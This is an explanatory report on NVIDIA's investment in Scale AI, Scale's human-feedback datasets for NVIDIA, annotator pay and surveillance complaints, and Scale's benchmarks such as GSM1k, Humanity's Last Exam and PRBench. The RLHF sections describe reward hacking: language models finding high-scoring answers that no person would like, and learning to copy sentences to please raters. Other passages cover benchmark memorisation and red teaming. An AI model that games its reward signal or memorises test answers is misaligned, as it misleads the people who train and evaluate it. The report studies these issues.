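# NVIDIA's investment in Scale AI and its ties to AI training data and evaluation

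## What did NVIDIA buy in Scale AI, and what is known of its stake?

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells data to AI developers. Its main business is data labelling, or annotation, in which it pays people to tag, rate or write examples that models learn from. One worker might draw a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph, while another reads two chatbot answers and marks the better one. Scale also tests finished models for companies and governments. NVIDIA, which designs most of the chips used to train these models, has bought Scale's data and some of its shares. Neither company is known to have disclosed how many shares NVIDIA bought.

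Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo started Scale in 2016 at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, when Wang was 19 and had dropped out of MIT. Their early customers were self-driving car companies such as Cruise and Waymo, which had huge amounts of camera and sensor data to label. Goldman (2024), in *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation*, reports that Scale helped OpenAI train GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 and turned to government and military clients in 2020. By May 2024 about 90% of its business came from spending on generative AI. Wang expected annual recurring revenue to reach $1.4 billion by the end of that year.

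Investors valued Scale at $90 million in a 2018 funding round and at about $1 billion a year later, according to Bernard and Efrati in *Supplier to Self-Driving Car Makers Nears Financing at $1 Billion Valuation*. Its valuation reached $7.3 billion in April 2021.

### The Series F

NVIDIA is named as an investor in the next round, the Series F. In *Scale's Series F* (Scale AI, 21 May 2024), Wang announced that the company had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $13.8 billion, in "a mix of primary and secondary". The venture firm Accel, an early backer, led the round. During the talks, The Information had reported that the deal would let Accel keep a large share of Scale. The sum then under discussion was hundreds of millions of dollars, so the round seems to have grown before it closed.

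Primary shares are newly issued, and the buyer's money goes to the company. Secondary shares already exist, and the money goes to whoever sells them, often an early employee or investor. Some of the $1 billion went to these sellers instead of Scale, but Scale did not disclose how much, or which kind of shares NVIDIA bought.

In the accompanying press release, Scale AI (2024) treated $13.8 billion as its value after the deal. At that valuation, investors bought about 7.2% of the company for $1 billion. Scale named 22 buyers, and an even split would have given each about $45 million of shares, or a third of one percent. But investors rarely split a round evenly, and the lead investor usually buys the most.

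Scale listed NVIDIA as a returning investor, along with venture firms such as Founders Fund and Tiger Global. New investors included Meta, Amazon and the venture arms of three other chip companies, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Accel also names NVIDIA and Meta as Scale customers. Amazon runs Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that competes with Scale for labelling work. AMD and Intel compete with NVIDIA in data-centre graphics chips. SOMO cites estimates that NVIDIA holds more than 90% of that market.

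AMD, Intel and NVIDIA compete for customers, but they had little reason to compete over a data supplier. Wang describes AI as resting on data, computing power and algorithms. If data gets better or cheaper, computing power becomes more valuable to people who use both, and every chipmaker stands to sell more. The three companies could therefore invest in Scale together without helping one another much.

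Ownership is a more sensitive issue for Scale's customers. A developer who orders training data has to tell Scale what it wants its model to learn, which gives a fair indication of what the developer is working on. It would not want a competitor with a large stake in Scale to see those orders. In 2024 the risk looked small because all the buyers in the round together bought only about 7% of the company, and Wang could still present Scale as a supplier to the entire industry. Meta's purchase of 49% a year later increased the risk and made that position harder to maintain.

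### When NVIDIA first invested

If NVIDIA was a returning investor in May 2024, it must have already held shares, but none of the rounds Scale had announced explains how NVIDIA got them.

In December 2020, Scale AI announced a $155 million Series D and mentioned NVIDIA only as a customer, alongside OpenAI, General Motors and Toyota. Four months later, *Scale AI's Series E* (Wang, 2021) listed nine investors in a $325 million round, and NVIDIA was not one of them. According to Goldman, that was the last round before the Series F.

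NVIDIA's absence from Wang's 2021 list is weak evidence that it was not yet a shareholder. The list also omits Thrive Capital, Spark Capital and the investor Nat Friedman, all of whom Scale counted as existing investors in 2024, so the company's announcements did not name every shareholder. NVIDIA could have taken a small part of an earlier round without publicity, or bought shares from an existing holder before the Series F.

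Scale's blog announcement and press release both list NVIDIA among the returning investors, but two other sources differ. McKay's *Scale AI Secures $1 Billion in New Funding* lists it among the new investors, and the startup database Employbl shows it only under the Series F. McKay's article is a short summary that otherwise repeats the names from the press release in the same order, so a copying error seems more likely than independent knowledge. Scale's own lists also differ from each other, since Qualcomm Ventures appears in the blog announcement but not in the press release of the same day. Still, Scale knew who its shareholders were, so NVIDIA probably held some shares before 2024, though the date of its first purchase appears to be undisclosed.

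### How much it put in

Scale gave no amount for any investor. NVIDIA, as a listed company, has to publish quarterly accounts, and these at least limit the possibilities.

The round closed in the quarter that ended on 28 July 2024. In its filing for that quarter, which Equibles reproduces, NVIDIA reported net additions of $294 million to all its holdings in private companies, and $421 million over the half-year, but did not name the companies. If all $294 million had gone into Scale at the Series F price, NVIDIA would have bought 2.1% of the company ($294 million divided by $13.8 billion). The same calculation with the half-year figure, which allows for a payment made before the announcement, gives 3.1%.

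NVIDIA's actual purchase was probably well below $294 million. AI News' *Nvidia's AI empire* (2025) lists four other large funding rounds that NVIDIA joined in May and June 2024, for the self-driving companies Wayve and Waabi, the data-management firm Weka and the robotics firm Bright Machines. Some of the $294 million presumably went to them. However, the figure is not a strict ceiling because it is net of sales. If NVIDIA sold other private holdings in the same months, its purchases came to more than $294 million.

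That calculation leaves out any Scale shares NVIDIA already owned, but the same filing helps limit how large that earlier stake could have been. NVIDIA carries private shares at cost and writes them up when similar shares of the same company sell at a higher price. Scale's valuation had nearly doubled since 2021, so a big block of shares bought at the 2021 price or lower should have produced a big gain that summer. NVIDIA booked $77 million in unrealized gains across all its private holdings for the quarter. If all of that came from Scale, the earlier stake was worth at most roughly $200 million at the new price, or about 1.4% of the company, depending on how far the price per share had risen. The inference fails if NVIDIA bought its first shares shortly before the Series F at close to the same price.

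The totals in the filings are consistent with a holding of a few percent at the very most, and quite possibly under 1%, though this is an inference. NVIDIA would have had little reason to single out a holding that small, since $294 million is less than 2% of the $16.6 billion of net income it earned that quarter.

NVIDIA's later accounts are even less useful for identifying its Scale stake, because its total private holdings have grown so much. Net additions to those holdings rose from $1.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 to $17.4 billion in the next, according to the annual filing reproduced by EDGAR Tools. NVIDIA reported private holdings of $47.9 billion as of 26 July 2026, up from $3.8 billion a year earlier, and again did not break the total down by company.

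Scale mentioned no board seat, veto or special right to information for any investor in the Series F, and the press release quotes a partner at Accel but nobody from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's accounting is weak evidence that it did not have a powerful position in Scale, at least by 2026. A company normally uses a treatment called the equity method for a business over which it has significant influence, and a board seat is one common sign of such influence. In its July 2026 filing, NVIDIA describes its equity-method holdings as investments in infrastructure financiers, which Scale is not. NVIDIA could still have smaller privileges, such as regular financial reports or a right to join later rounds, which private investors often negotiate and seldom publish.

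### Which part of NVIDIA bought the shares

In a 2023 blog post, NVIDIA described three ways it supports startups. Its corporate development team, under Vishal Bhagwati, makes what the company calls corporate investments, chosen for strategic collaboration. NVentures, its venture capital arm under Sid Siddeek, looks for strong financial returns as well as companies that use NVIDIA's technology. The Inception programme is free to join and gives startups technical and marketing help and introductions to outside investors. More than 17,000 startups had joined when the post was published.

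The Scale shares most likely belong with the corporate investments. Scale's announcement lists "NVIDIA" but names the investing arms of several other companies (AMD Ventures, Intel Capital, Qualcomm Ventures, ServiceNow Ventures and Cisco Investments), so the names were apparently chosen with care. SiliconANGLE's *AI training data provider Scale AI closes $1B round at $13.8B valuation* (2024) likewise reported that Intel and AMD contributed through their venture arms, but said only that NVIDIA took part. However, the announcement also lists Meta and Amazon by their company names, and a startup might well prefer a famous parent company's name to that of its little-known fund.

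Other checks add little evidence on whether NVIDIA invested in Scale directly or through its venture fund, NVentures. The fund's own page, NVIDIA's *NVentures*, does not feature Scale, but it shows only a selection of companies. In the 2023 blog post, NVIDIA named 18 NVentures companies and 12 corporate investments, and Scale is in neither group. The data firm PitchBook counts NVIDIA's own deals separately from those of NVentures. AI News cites these counts and then includes Scale in a list of large rounds with NVIDIA as a named participant. That list would be good evidence of a direct investment if it excluded NVentures deals, but AI News states the exclusion only for the totals.

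The label matters because a corporate investment would suggest that NVIDIA wanted more from the relationship than a profit on the shares. That is plausible, since NVIDIA was already buying Scale's data.

### Did NVIDIA finance its own customer?

NVIDIA says it makes these investments to widen the market around its products. In the blog post, it wrote of joint innovation and of supporting companies that rely on its technology, and said the investments augment its own research and development. NVIDIA took part in 12 venture rounds in 2022, 54 in 2024 and nearly 67 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited in Invezz's *How Nvidia is funding the AI boom with billions in global startups* (2026).

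Critics describe a loop in which NVIDIA invests in a company, the company spends the money on NVIDIA's chips, and the sale looks like independent demand. Some of NVIDIA's deals come close to this. AI News cites a Bloomberg report that NVIDIA would invest up to $2 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in a deal meant to help xAI buy NVIDIA equipment. In August 2026 NVIDIA agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an affiliate of OpenAI at a site in Ohio. In return, the site will host only NVIDIA's AI equipment, with limited exceptions, according to NVIDIA's July 2026 filing. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder, has rejected the criticism, saying that NVIDIA's money is a small fraction of what the leading developers need.

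Scale is a poor example of the loop in which NVIDIA's investment comes back as chip purchases. It sells human work and the software that organises it, so its main expense is probably labellers rather than chips. Any of NVIDIA's money spent on secondary shares went to the sellers, so Scale could not have used it to buy chips. Even if Scale had spent the entire $294 million on NVIDIA hardware, it would have barely affected NVIDIA's revenue.

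The known payments between the two companies went from NVIDIA to Scale, for data. These could also be called circular, since they added to the revenue of a company NVIDIA partly owned, but its stake was only a percent or so, and almost all the benefit went to other shareholders. NVIDIA may also have funded Scale indirectly by investing in Scale's customers. It first invested in the language-model company Cohere in 2023, and Goldman reported that Scale's workers helped to train Cohere's models. Nobody has published figures showing how much of NVIDIA's investment, if any, reached Scale this way.

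A newer version of the criticism applies better to Scale. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*, quotes an analyst's warning that NVIDIA is "double exposed" if the boom slows, meaning that its chip sales and the value of its shares in other companies would fall together. This holds even if Scale never buys a chip, because largely the same developers buy Scale's data and NVIDIA's processors, and a developer short of money can cut spending on both. The sum NVIDIA has at risk in Scale is tiny beside the rest of its holdings. Its investments in other companies had reached $109.7 billion by 25 October 2026, according to Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026).

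## How does Scale produce human feedback data, and how has NVIDIA used it?

In the cases NVIDIA has published, it mostly paid Scale for human ratings of chatbot answers. AI developers call these ratings preference data and use them in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. That makes it fluent, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer that a computer could train against, but most people can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a score to train the model on.

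### How RLHF works

OpenAI's best-known early use of the method was InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. People first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. The model then produced four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and people ranked each set. Ranking is efficient because ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

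OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's. The gap between the two scores represents the probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer, so a gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%.

In the last step, the language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People do not need to read these answers, so a modest number of human judgements can guide a very long training run.

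The weakness is that the reward model only imitates the raters. A language model under enough pressure will find strange answers that score well and that no person would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 2.3β points.

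### Scale's work for OpenAI

That formula comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which reports the OpenAI experiments behind the statement that Scale helped train GPT-2. OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 on web text when Scale's workers became involved. OpenAI sent Scale a passage with four possible continuations, and a worker sent back the number of the one they judged best. The researchers gave the workers written instructions and about 100 examples they had labelled.

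This worked with very little data for simple changes of style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the new model wrote continuations that raters preferred to the original's 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description.

The model did less well at summaries. With 60,000 labels, it learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on a set of Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues took this as a sign that the raters were not judging what the researchers cared about. The instructions penalised mistakes but not copying, and copied sentences are usually true. Checking for copying is also quick, so a rater who looked mainly for that could get through more work.

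Agreement was low as well. The researchers picked the same continuation as one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They agreed with Scale's labellers 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on Reddit summaries. Some disagreement is unavoidable when the four options are similar, but the gap between 60% and 38% suggests that the labellers often applied a different standard. Scale also had to check its workers during training, so the reward model might already have been trained on some of a poor worker's labels by the time Scale caught the problem. OpenAI's researchers planned to collect labels in batches from then on.

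For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale and the freelance marketplace Upwork. It chose them with a screening test and answered their questions in a shared chat room. These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

The labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A second group, which had produced no training data, had similar preferences, but it came from the same vendors, so the check was limited. Ouyang and colleagues described the result only as alignment with a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers.

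### NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA wanted data that anyone could use commercially, which gave it a legal reason to pay for human ratings. Other developers were using GPT-4 to rate answers, which is cheaper, but the companies behind such models forbid customers to use their output to build competing models.

NVIDIA's first attempt at a human feedback dataset was *HelpSteer* (2023). About 200 US annotators, hired through Scale, scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Scale also wrote roughly half the prompts. The dataset has more than 37,000 answers, but only one person rated each.

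NVIDIA changed the procedure for the next dataset, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). (The first author is Zhilin Wang of NVIDIA, not Alexandr Wang of Scale.) Scale supplied about 1,000 US annotators this time. At least three of them scored each answer from 0 to 4 on the same five qualities, and two more scored it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Each annotator saw both answers to a prompt one after the other, which made it easier to score them consistently relative to each other. Scale's workers also wrote 5.9% of the answers, and NVIDIA's own models generated most of the rest.

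NVIDIA measured how closely annotators agreed using quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa. It is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. A four-point disagreement counts sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Annotators' agreement on helpfulness started at 0.465. NVIDIA and Scale then clarified the guidelines, for instance on how to rate an answer to an unclear request. Scale removed annotators who often disagreed with the others, and only the three closest sets of scores were kept for each answer. These changes raised agreement to 0.706. NVIDIA then dropped the roughly 10% of samples on which the remaining raters differed by more than two points, which raised agreement to 0.791.

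NVIDIA and Scale discarded about half of the annotations. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each. At three sets of scores per answer, that makes about 64,000 sets, so Scale's workers probably produced roughly 128,000.

Part of the rise in agreement is automatic, because removing the scores that disagree makes the rest agree more. The 0.791 therefore measures agreement in the remaining data, and is weaker evidence of how far a thousand people share an idea of helpfulness. Some of the discarded scores must have reflected honest differences of taste. Wang and colleagues accepted this, so they allowed a spread of two points.

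### From five scores to one

NVIDIA trained its reward models to predict the five scores, whereas OpenAI trained its reward models on choices between answers. The predicted scores then have to be combined into one number. For a reward model built on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, NVIDIA weighted helpfulness at 0.65, correctness at 0.8, coherence at 0.45, complexity at 0.55 and verbosity at −0.4.

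Suppose the reward model scores one answer 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 on those qualities. Its total is 2.6 + 3.2 + 1.8 + 1.1 − 0.8 = 7.9. A second answer, slightly less helpful and correct but wordier, scores 3, 3, 4, 2 and 3. Its total is 1.95 + 2.4 + 1.8 + 1.1 − 1.2 = 6.05, so the first answer ranks higher.

RewardBench, a benchmark released in 2024, tests exactly this kind of choice. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model gets a point if it scores the better one higher. Guessing would earn 50%. NVIDIA trained the same Llama 3 70B base on four datasets and compared the results (in percent):

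| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| Open Assistant (volunteers) | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

All four datasets were good enough for easy chat, where HelpSteer2 scored slightly below two of the others. HelpSteer2's lead came mainly from safety and from the hard chat questions, where both answers look good at first.

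Scale's annotators produced both the best and the worst dataset in the table, so hiring Scale was not enough to get good data. HelpSteer2 had more raters per answer, stricter filtering, different prompts, and answers from stronger models, so the comparison does not show which of these differences caused the gap in quality.

NVIDIA also chose the weights by searching for those that scored highest on RewardBench itself, which inflates the 88.8%. The effect is probably small. For a larger reward model trained on the same data, using helpfulness alone lowered the score by only one percentage point, while HelpSteer2 led HH-RLHF by almost 15.

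NVIDIA tested whether the reward model could improve a language model, using several training methods. For the reward, it used only the first three terms of the sum, leaving out complexity and verbosity. With the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI had used, a Llama model's score on MT Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. A different method, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, raised the TruthfulQA score to 0.63. The model had already trained on 100,000 conversations, about 93% of them written by other AI models, so Scale's human data was a small part of its training data.

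### What replaced HelpSteer2

In 2025 NVIDIA researchers called RewardBench "no longer relevant" because the best models scored above 95% and some of its questions contained clues to the right answer. In many of its maths problems, for example, the right and wrong solutions were laid out differently, so a reward model could tell them apart by format alone.

That judgment comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a dataset about four times as large as NVIDIA's previous set of preferences. In each of its 40,476 samples, annotators say which of two answers is better and by how much, and give a short reason. Scale recruited and managed the annotators for three of the four domains (general questions, science and mathematics, and code), which make up 80% of the samples. Translated, an Italian company, handled the fourth, which covers 13 languages other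 than English.

NVIDIA had kept code out of HelpSteer2 because the annotators lacked the expertise. For the new dataset, it required annotators to have software engineering experience for code and a relevant degree for science. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Reward models trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, both about ten points above the best earlier reward models.

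Because two vendors labeled the dataset, their judgments can be compared. Scale's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale may train its annotators to be decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so the answers differed less. Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Scale's annotators also worked on NVIDIA's previous preference dataset, where verdicts clustered near a tie, and the coding prompts drew firm verdicts even though they came from the same collection as the multilingual ones. A buyer who changes vendors should at least check for such a shift, because a reward model trained on the data will learn it.

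### Who supplied NVIDIA's later data

NVIDIA started the annotation for HelpSteer3-Preference in August 2024 and released the data in March 2025, three months before Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale. The dataset therefore doesn't show whether NVIDIA remained a Scale customer after that purchase.

NVIDIA's next example of human data dates from July 2025, just after the deal. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of professional work in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. When describing recruitment, the paper mentions only "our vendor", which could be Scale or one of its competitors.

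By then, human work had shifted toward tasks with no single right answer, because developers can check many answers in mathematics and programming automatically. For ProfBench, 38 experts wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague, with 15 to 60 criteria for marking each one. Each task took an expert 10 to 20 hours. When other experts repeated some of the marking, agreement reached 0.912, compared with an initial 0.465 on a related statistic for HelpSteer2. People seem to agree much more easily on whether a report mentions a particular risk than on how helpful it is.

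### Pay and monitoring of annotators

Wang and colleagues report that ProfBench's experts often earned more per hour than a full-time job in their field would pay. The conference that published the HelpSteer2 paper asks authors for workers' hourly wages and total pay. NVIDIA answered that Scale was not comfortable sharing these figures because they were commercially sensitive. Scale had told NVIDIA that the pay was fair by local standards.

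The ethics statement in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), NVIDIA's follow-up to HelpSteer2, gives more detail but still no figures. Scale sets pay according to the project, the skills it needs and the local cost of living, and draws on the Anker methodology, a way to estimate a living wage. Workers can see the rate on Scale's platform, report concerns anonymously to a hotline, and take pay disputes to trained staff. The statement mostly describes Scale's policies, and readers cannot tell how well they worked in practice without the pay rates or the number of unpaid hours.

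Outlier, Scale's platform for freelancers, has more than 900,000 of them, according to the European privacy group noyb. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), noyb argues that companies that organise work through online platforms wrongly treat workers as self-employed, which lowers their wages and often denies them social benefits.

On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five privacy complaints against Scale under the EU's data protection law, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that a tool from the analytics company Fullstory logged a worker's cursor movements and typing. Reuters counted up to 19 trackers in the filings it saw. The complaints also challenge repeated identity checks that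 use face images and government documents, and allege that Scale ignored some workers' requests to see their data.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It said that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them, and that it uses the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential projects and pay people accurately. Regulators had not ruled on the complaints when they became public.

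Scale's own documents complicate its point about consent. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises a notice from August 2026 about software that takes a picture of the worker's screen roughly once a minute on some projects. According to the notice, Scale's legal basis for this monitoring is "legitimate interests" rather than consent, which requires a company to weigh its needs against the worker's rights. Workers who refuse can stay on Outlier, but they cannot do paid work on projects that require the software. An automated alert can also lead Scale to withhold a worker's pay.

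Scale says this software does not record typing beyond what appears on the screen. The French complaint is about a different tool, so Scale's statement does not address it.

The complaints do not appear to involve NVIDIA's published datasets. The HelpSteer2 annotators were all in the United States, and NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference more than a year before May 2026, when a worker made the network recording cited in the Dutch complaint. But customers' demands are part of the reason for such monitoring. NVIDIA barred its HelpSteer3-Preference annotators from using AI tools because it was paying for human judgement, and a vendor can hardly enforce that rule on people working at home without some monitoring.

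## What has Scale done in model evaluation and government work?

The people who write Scale's training data can also test models. A lawyer who writes good answers for a model to imitate can also write hard questions and list the points a good answer should cover. Other workers do red teaming, in which they try to make a model break its own safety rules. AI developers were already paying for such work by 2023. According to Scale AI's *SEAL* (2023), developers wrote their own safety criteria and hired Scale's experts to apply them, so each company repeated much the same work with slightly different rules. Yue adds in *Trustworthy human evaluations for Large Language Models* that in-house testing takes developers a lot of staff time.

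In November 2023 Scale set up the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL) under Summer Yue, who had led RLHF research for Google's Bard chatbot. SEAL became part of a larger research group in March 2026. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) describes the group as also covering AI agents, training methods and work with governments.

### Leaderboards with private questions

In May 2024, SEAL began publishing leaderboards for coding, maths, instruction following and languages other than English. The first rankings included 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*.

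Questions from public tests tend to spread across the web, and models trained on web text may remember the answers. Scale therefore kept its questions private. But to test a commercial model, it has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could save them. In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale said it would normally rank a model only if its developer had not seen the questions before, and that it would grey out any exceptions and note the risk.

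By October 2026 Scale Labs had 19 leaderboards on its main page, some with private questions and others with public ones. The top scores ranged from 99.4% on a set of software engineering tasks to 21.25% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can do paid remote work. Scale also runs SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by users' votes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), the voters are in more than 100 countries and are unpaid but get free access to the models.

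### GSM1k and memorised arithmetic

The maths leaderboard grew out of an experiment on memorisation. GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, had become a standard test, and the best models scored above 95%. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had human annotators write similar problems without help from AI. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Scale discarded any problem where their answer differed from the writer's. After further checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 new problems remained, and these became GSM1k.

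The new problems closely resembled the old ones. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones.

A model that had really learned arithmetic should therefore have scored about the same on both sets. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and the Phi and Mistral families did fairly consistently worse on it. Models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k, as one would expect if they had trained on it, though the relationship was moderate (r² = 0.36). Memorisation accounted for only part of these models' ability. Phi-2, for example, scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems.

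The strongest models showed almost no drop. Scale had a commercial interest in finding public tests unreliable because it sells private ones, but the public test was still roughly accurate for the models most buyers were comparing.

GSM1k is now too easy a test to separate good models. Scale AI's *Leaderboards* lists a top score of 96.6% in maths, and Scale has since moved that ranking to its "Legacy" section.

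### Humanity's Last Exam

Scale made its best-known benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. In the paper of the same name, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe a set of very hard academic questions with short answers that a computer can mark. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and received more than 70,000 submissions. They first gave each question to several leading models and kept it only if the models failed (or, on multiple choice, did no better than guessing). That left 13,000 for human reviewers with graduate degrees, whom Scale recruited through Outlier. The final public set has 2,500 questions, and the organisers kept others private.

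The first models tested scored below 10% and were usually confident in their wrong answers. By November 2026 the top score on Scale's leaderboard was 54.8%.

Some of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI research agents, reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* summarises the audit. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, but only five atoms of it have ever been made, and it is predicted to be a solid.

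FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, in which reviewers did not have to check an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The filter also made errors more common, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers and all of them got past the models, those 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that reached human reviewers.

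Phan and colleagues replied with their own checks, estimating that experts disagreed with the official answers at a rate of 15.4% for the public set and about 18% for a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. The 18% rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they considered closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree before an answer counts as wrong. Even the 18% rate is large compared with the gaps between leading models, which are only a few points.

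The exam's physics questions may be worse. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 of them, which rechecked those that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. It found 86 of the 202 (43%) faulty. Across four physics benchmarks, only 12 of the 250 answers marked wrong were the model's mistake. A score of 55% on the exam therefore doesn't mean that the model can't answer the other 45%.

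The Center for AI Safety now maintains a corrected version, HLE-Rolling, and updated it in September 2026. *HLE-Verified* (2026) offers a separate revision.

### Professional Reasoning Bench

Legal and financial questions often have no single right answer, so Scale needed a different way to grade the answers. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 600 finance and 500 legal questions based on their own work. They also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each question, weighted from −10 for a very harmful error to +10 for something essential.

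An AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, checks which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the weights of those criteria divided by the highest possible sum. Suppose three good points have weights of 10, 6 and 4, and one error has a weight of −8. If an answer makes the first two points and the error, its score is (10 + 6 − 8) / 20 = 0.4. The model's agreement with experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.603) was close to the experts' agreement with each other (0.589).

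When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best scores were 51% in finance and 50% in law. On the harder half of the questions, the best scores were 39% and 37%, respectively. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 now leads both full rankings, with 59.5% in finance in October 2026 and 61.2% in law that December, according to Scale Labs.

Newer models do not always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1% in law, below the 49.9% of GPT-5 Pro, which was among the first models tested. The benchmark seems to reward something other than general ability, perhaps how many of the expected points an answer mentions.

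### Ranking customers and an owner

Scale ranks models made by companies that buy its training data, so it has a reason to keep its largest customers happy. It also ranks its shareholders' models. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL is near the middle of the legal ranking, and NVIDIA's stake is probably too small to create much of a conflict of interest. Meta's 49% stake is a more serious concern. Its Muse models led at least five of the 19 leaderboards in October 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, now runs the Meta unit that develops them.

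Meta's results have a plausible innocent explanation, because Scale's rankings are consistent with results from an outside test and with what Meta itself had said. An earlier Muse Spark beat all its rivals on the hard version of HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, which uses the same kind of weighted criteria as PRBench. Meta also admitted that the model was weaker at coding, and no Muse model was in the top three on any of Scale's software engineering leaderboards.

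Keeping the questions private does little to settle the matter, because although developers can't study the test, Scale still knows the questions, and outsiders can't rerun the test to check its results. Scale could also give a customer an advantage without leaking the questions. If it sells a developer thousands of legal questions with criteria, written by similar lawyers under similar instructions, the developer's model will probably do better on PRBench. The model may also become better at law, so this is not exactly cheating, but a rival that buys its data elsewhere would be at a disadvantage. There seems to be no public evidence that Meta has benefited in this way.

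Publishing the questions and the method is a better safeguard against biased scoring. Anyone can download PRBench and test the same models, so a false score would be fairly easy to catch. Artificial Analysis reports a top score of 55.5% on *Humanity's Last Exam*, close to Scale's. According to Liu, OpenAI recommends Scale's SWE-Bench Pro for testing coding ability, which is also reassuring because OpenAI competes with Meta.

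But models can memorise public questions. Scale Labs still says a model can be ranked only the first time its developer encounters the questions. That rule can do little to prevent memorisation on PRBench, where the questions are public and the legal ranking includes 19 OpenAI models.

A model that had memorised a benchmark's public questions should do worse on its private ones, so comparing the two scores would help detect memorisation. Scale has kept some questions private for this purpose in both PRBench and Humanity's Last Exam, but it does not report scores on the exam's private set. Publishing them would be an easy improvement, especially if an outside organisation ran the test.

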